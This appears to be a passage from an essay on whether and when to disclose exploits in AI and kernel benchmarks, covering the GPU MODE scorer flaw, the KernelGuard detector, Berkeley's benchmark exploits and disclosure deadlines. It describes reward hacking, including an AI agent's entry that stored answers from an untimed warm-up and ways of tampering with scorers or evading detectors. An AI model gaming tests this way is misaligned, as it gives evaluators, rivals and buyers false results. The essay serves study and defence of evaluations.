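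### A public audit of GPU MODE

GPU MODE is a community whose contests rank kernels, the small programs that carry out heavy calculations on graphics chips, by running time. *GPU MODE Home Challenge Evaluator Audit* (josusanmartin, 2026) showed that 11 of GPU MODE's live leaderboards had accepted entries that bypassed the scorer. The scorer loaded an entrant's code into the same running program as its own checks, so the code could alter those checks. In one contest, the bypass scored 11.5 microseconds, while the best honest entry took 39,927.

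The audit, published on 7 March 2026, found the same design in the code of at least 21 other contests. It also found signs that other people had used the flaw. An entry from 27 November 2025 had a reported time of 0.001 microseconds, which would require a single chip to perform about 172 billion billion operations a second. That impossible score was still on the leaderboard more than three months later. On 4 March, another user had submitted a file whose name marked it as a proof of concept. At least three people had apparently found the flaw independently, so a quiet fix would not have kept it secret.

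The document includes draft wording for a disclosure, but no date on which the organisers received it. Its tests also placed invalid scores on live leaderboards, which proved the flaw but put more false results among the honest ones. By contrast, *Exploiting Leaderboards for Large-Scale Distribution of Malicious Models* (2025), which examined how a high rank could help harmful models reach users, kept its experiments off live leaderboards and disclosed its findings to the maintainers.

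GPU MODE later screened entries with a program called KernelGuard. *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat*, by Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues, describes how it works. KernelGuard applies rules written by experts and flags run times that are physically impossible on the hardware. A language model also looks for cheats, and its most confident findings become new rules, which need much less computation than the model.

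In three contests sponsored by the chip maker AMD, hacks made up 3.45% of submissions (4,889 of 141,800) before GPU MODE added KernelGuard and 0.37% (152 of 40,998) afterwards. At the earlier rate, about 1,414 of the later submissions would have been hacks. The whole record covers 32 days.

Chance cannot explain a fall of that size, but KernelGuard may not be the only cause, and there was no similar contest without it for comparison. Some cheaters may have left as the contests went on, or switched to tricks that KernelGuard could not detect. The figures also count submissions rather than entrants, and one agent can send hundreds, so the number of entrants who stopped cheating could be small.

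An exploit reached the top of another GPU MODE leaderboard in July 2026. Twinkle, an AI agent that was working for one of the entrants, explains how it worked in *The 1.2 ms Eigensolver That Never Ran*. The entry computed its answers during an untimed warm-up, stored them, and returned them during the timed run. The entry took 1.2 milliseconds, compared with 7.1 for second place, and every answer was correct.

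Twinkle's post described the flaw after the entry came off the leaderboard, and suggested giving each timed run new data. Because this fix was only a suggestion, the flaw may still have been open when the post appeared. The entrant's remaining entry ranked 27th, at about 40 milliseconds.

### Exploits for eight benchmarks at once

In April 2026, a month before releasing the BenchJack paper, a team at the University of California, Berkeley, published the results of its attacks on eight well-known agent benchmarks. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the exploits scored 98% or more on seven of them and 73% on OSWorld, without solving any tasks.

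Buntz does not say whether the maintainers had advance notice, and there seems to be no public record of an entrant copying the exploits. The lack of known copying is only slightly reassuring. An entrant who used an exploit on every task would have drawn attention with a near-perfect score, but one who used it on a few tasks might have gone unnoticed.

Even with notice, some maintainers could not have fixed their benchmarks in a month or two, because benchmarks such as SWE-bench Verified needed a new design, not just a patch. If the exploit is published in the meantime, readers at least know that a high score needs checking.

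The team could have given that warning with less technical detail. Its May paper includes short samples of exploit code, which help maintainers test a repair but also make cheating easier. A platform can avoid this by first publishing the cause of the flaw and the affected versions, then adding the code once maintainers have had time to fix it.

### The case for keeping quiet

The main risk of publishing an exploit is that other entrants will copy it. In Parameter Golf, a public exploit spread within hours. However, a copied exploit works only until the flaw is fixed, so a working repair ends the risk on the platform's own leaderboard. A quiet repair may also be impossible when a benchmark's code is public. Poolside, for example, sent its fixes to the four benchmarks through their public code pages, where anyone could see what had been leaking.

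Entrants can also study a published detector. SinatrasC's *KernelGuard* is a free detector that anyone can install and run on a piece of code, so a cheat could keep changing an entry until it passed. *CANN Bench* (2026), which tests AI-written code for Huawei's AI chips, publishes the principles behind its defences but withholds the details of what triggers them.

That compromise suits rules that detect particular tricks, but a change to the test itself doesn't need that secrecy. If each timed run uses new data, a cheat who knows this still has no stored answer to return. Publishing a detector also lets honest entrants find false alarms before they submit.

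False alarms are the third reason for caution, because a public accusation is hard to take back. *When the AI Safety Net Catches the Wrong Fish* is one entrant's account of a kernel contest run by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The contest used Claude to detect reward hacking, and the entrant reports that it flagged honest work. The entrant has a stake in the matter, but experts also disagree about such cases. Two members of Luo's team independently sorted 39 passing runs into legitimate passes, deliberate exploits, and undeserved passes without clear evidence of intent. They agreed on 31, and one was consistently stricter than the other.

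A platform can publish a flaw and the corrected scores without accusing anyone. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a test of long engineering tasks, counts an exploit attempt only if the agent's commands show its purpose, and people check each finding. Its published audit lists 11 borderline cases separately. josusanmartin advises against calling other people's entries confirmed exploits before the organisers check them, but states in the same document that two named users exploited the flaw. Saying nothing does not fully protect entrants, because rivals may assume cheating when an entry disappears without explanation.

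### The case for openness

Honest rivals need to know that a score is false, or they may waste time and money trying to match it. If a platform removes the entry without explaining why, other entrants might use the same method in good faith. The platform could also announce that a method is banned without explaining how it works, but a vague ban leads to disputes, and Parameter Golf's entrants were already complaining that OpenAI had banned the n-gram cache retroactively.

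Buyers have even less information than rivals. Ganhotra imagines an engineering director who sees a score of 70% on SWE-bench Verified in a vendor's presentation and reorganises a team around the product. The director does not know that the model may have seen some of the tasks in training, or that OpenAI, which introduced the benchmark, no longer recommends it for the strongest models. Ganhotra therefore demands an audit trail for scores on companies' private benchmarks too, since outsiders cannot check them.

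By this standard, a general warning is not enough. Ganhotra criticises OpenAI for announcing that many of SWE-bench Pro's public tasks were broken without publishing its verdict on each task, so other evaluators could not leave out the broken tasks and recalculate their scores. Most buyers would probably never read an audit trail, but journalists and competing vendors might, and that would give a vendor a reason to quote the corrected score.

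Related benchmarks are the best reason to publish an exploit eventually, because a maintainer can privately notify only the people they know about. After SWE-bench repaired its containers, evaluators and developers around the world still had old copies, and a public announcement was the only practical way to reach them all.

Even a public fix does not always reach related benchmarks. The programming contest site Codeforces lets participants submit inputs that break programs that passed the original tests, and adds every successful input to the final tests. *Every benchmark is broken*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, notes that the makers of one AI benchmark praised this feature but left Codeforces' test cases out of their public test set. As a result, some incorrect solutions still pass.

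### How long to wait

Giving private notice and then publishing the exploit after a deadline keeps the advantages of private notice while still informing everyone else. Google gives software vendors 90 days, but a leaderboard usually needs less time because it does not have to wait for millions of users to install an update.

Suppose that, in the earlier example, five of the ten siblings make the repair within a month of private notice and the other five ignore the notice. While the flaw stays secret, the exploit taints 2 entries a month across those five. If publication raises the exploit's use to 20% and makes the five finish the repair in another month, the exploit taints 20 entries in that month. Publication therefore reduces the total only if the five would otherwise have waited more than ten months. A maintainer should give siblings that are working on a repair some extra time, but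 it has little reason to keep waiting for those that never reply.

A one-month deadline would be useless in a contest as short as Parameter Golf. Its entries were also public, so OpenAI could not keep an exploit secret and could only rule on it quickly. Organisers who need more time to decide could mark a suspicious entry as provisional, much as Arena labels some new scores "preliminary". That would warn rivals the same day without declaring the entry invalid.
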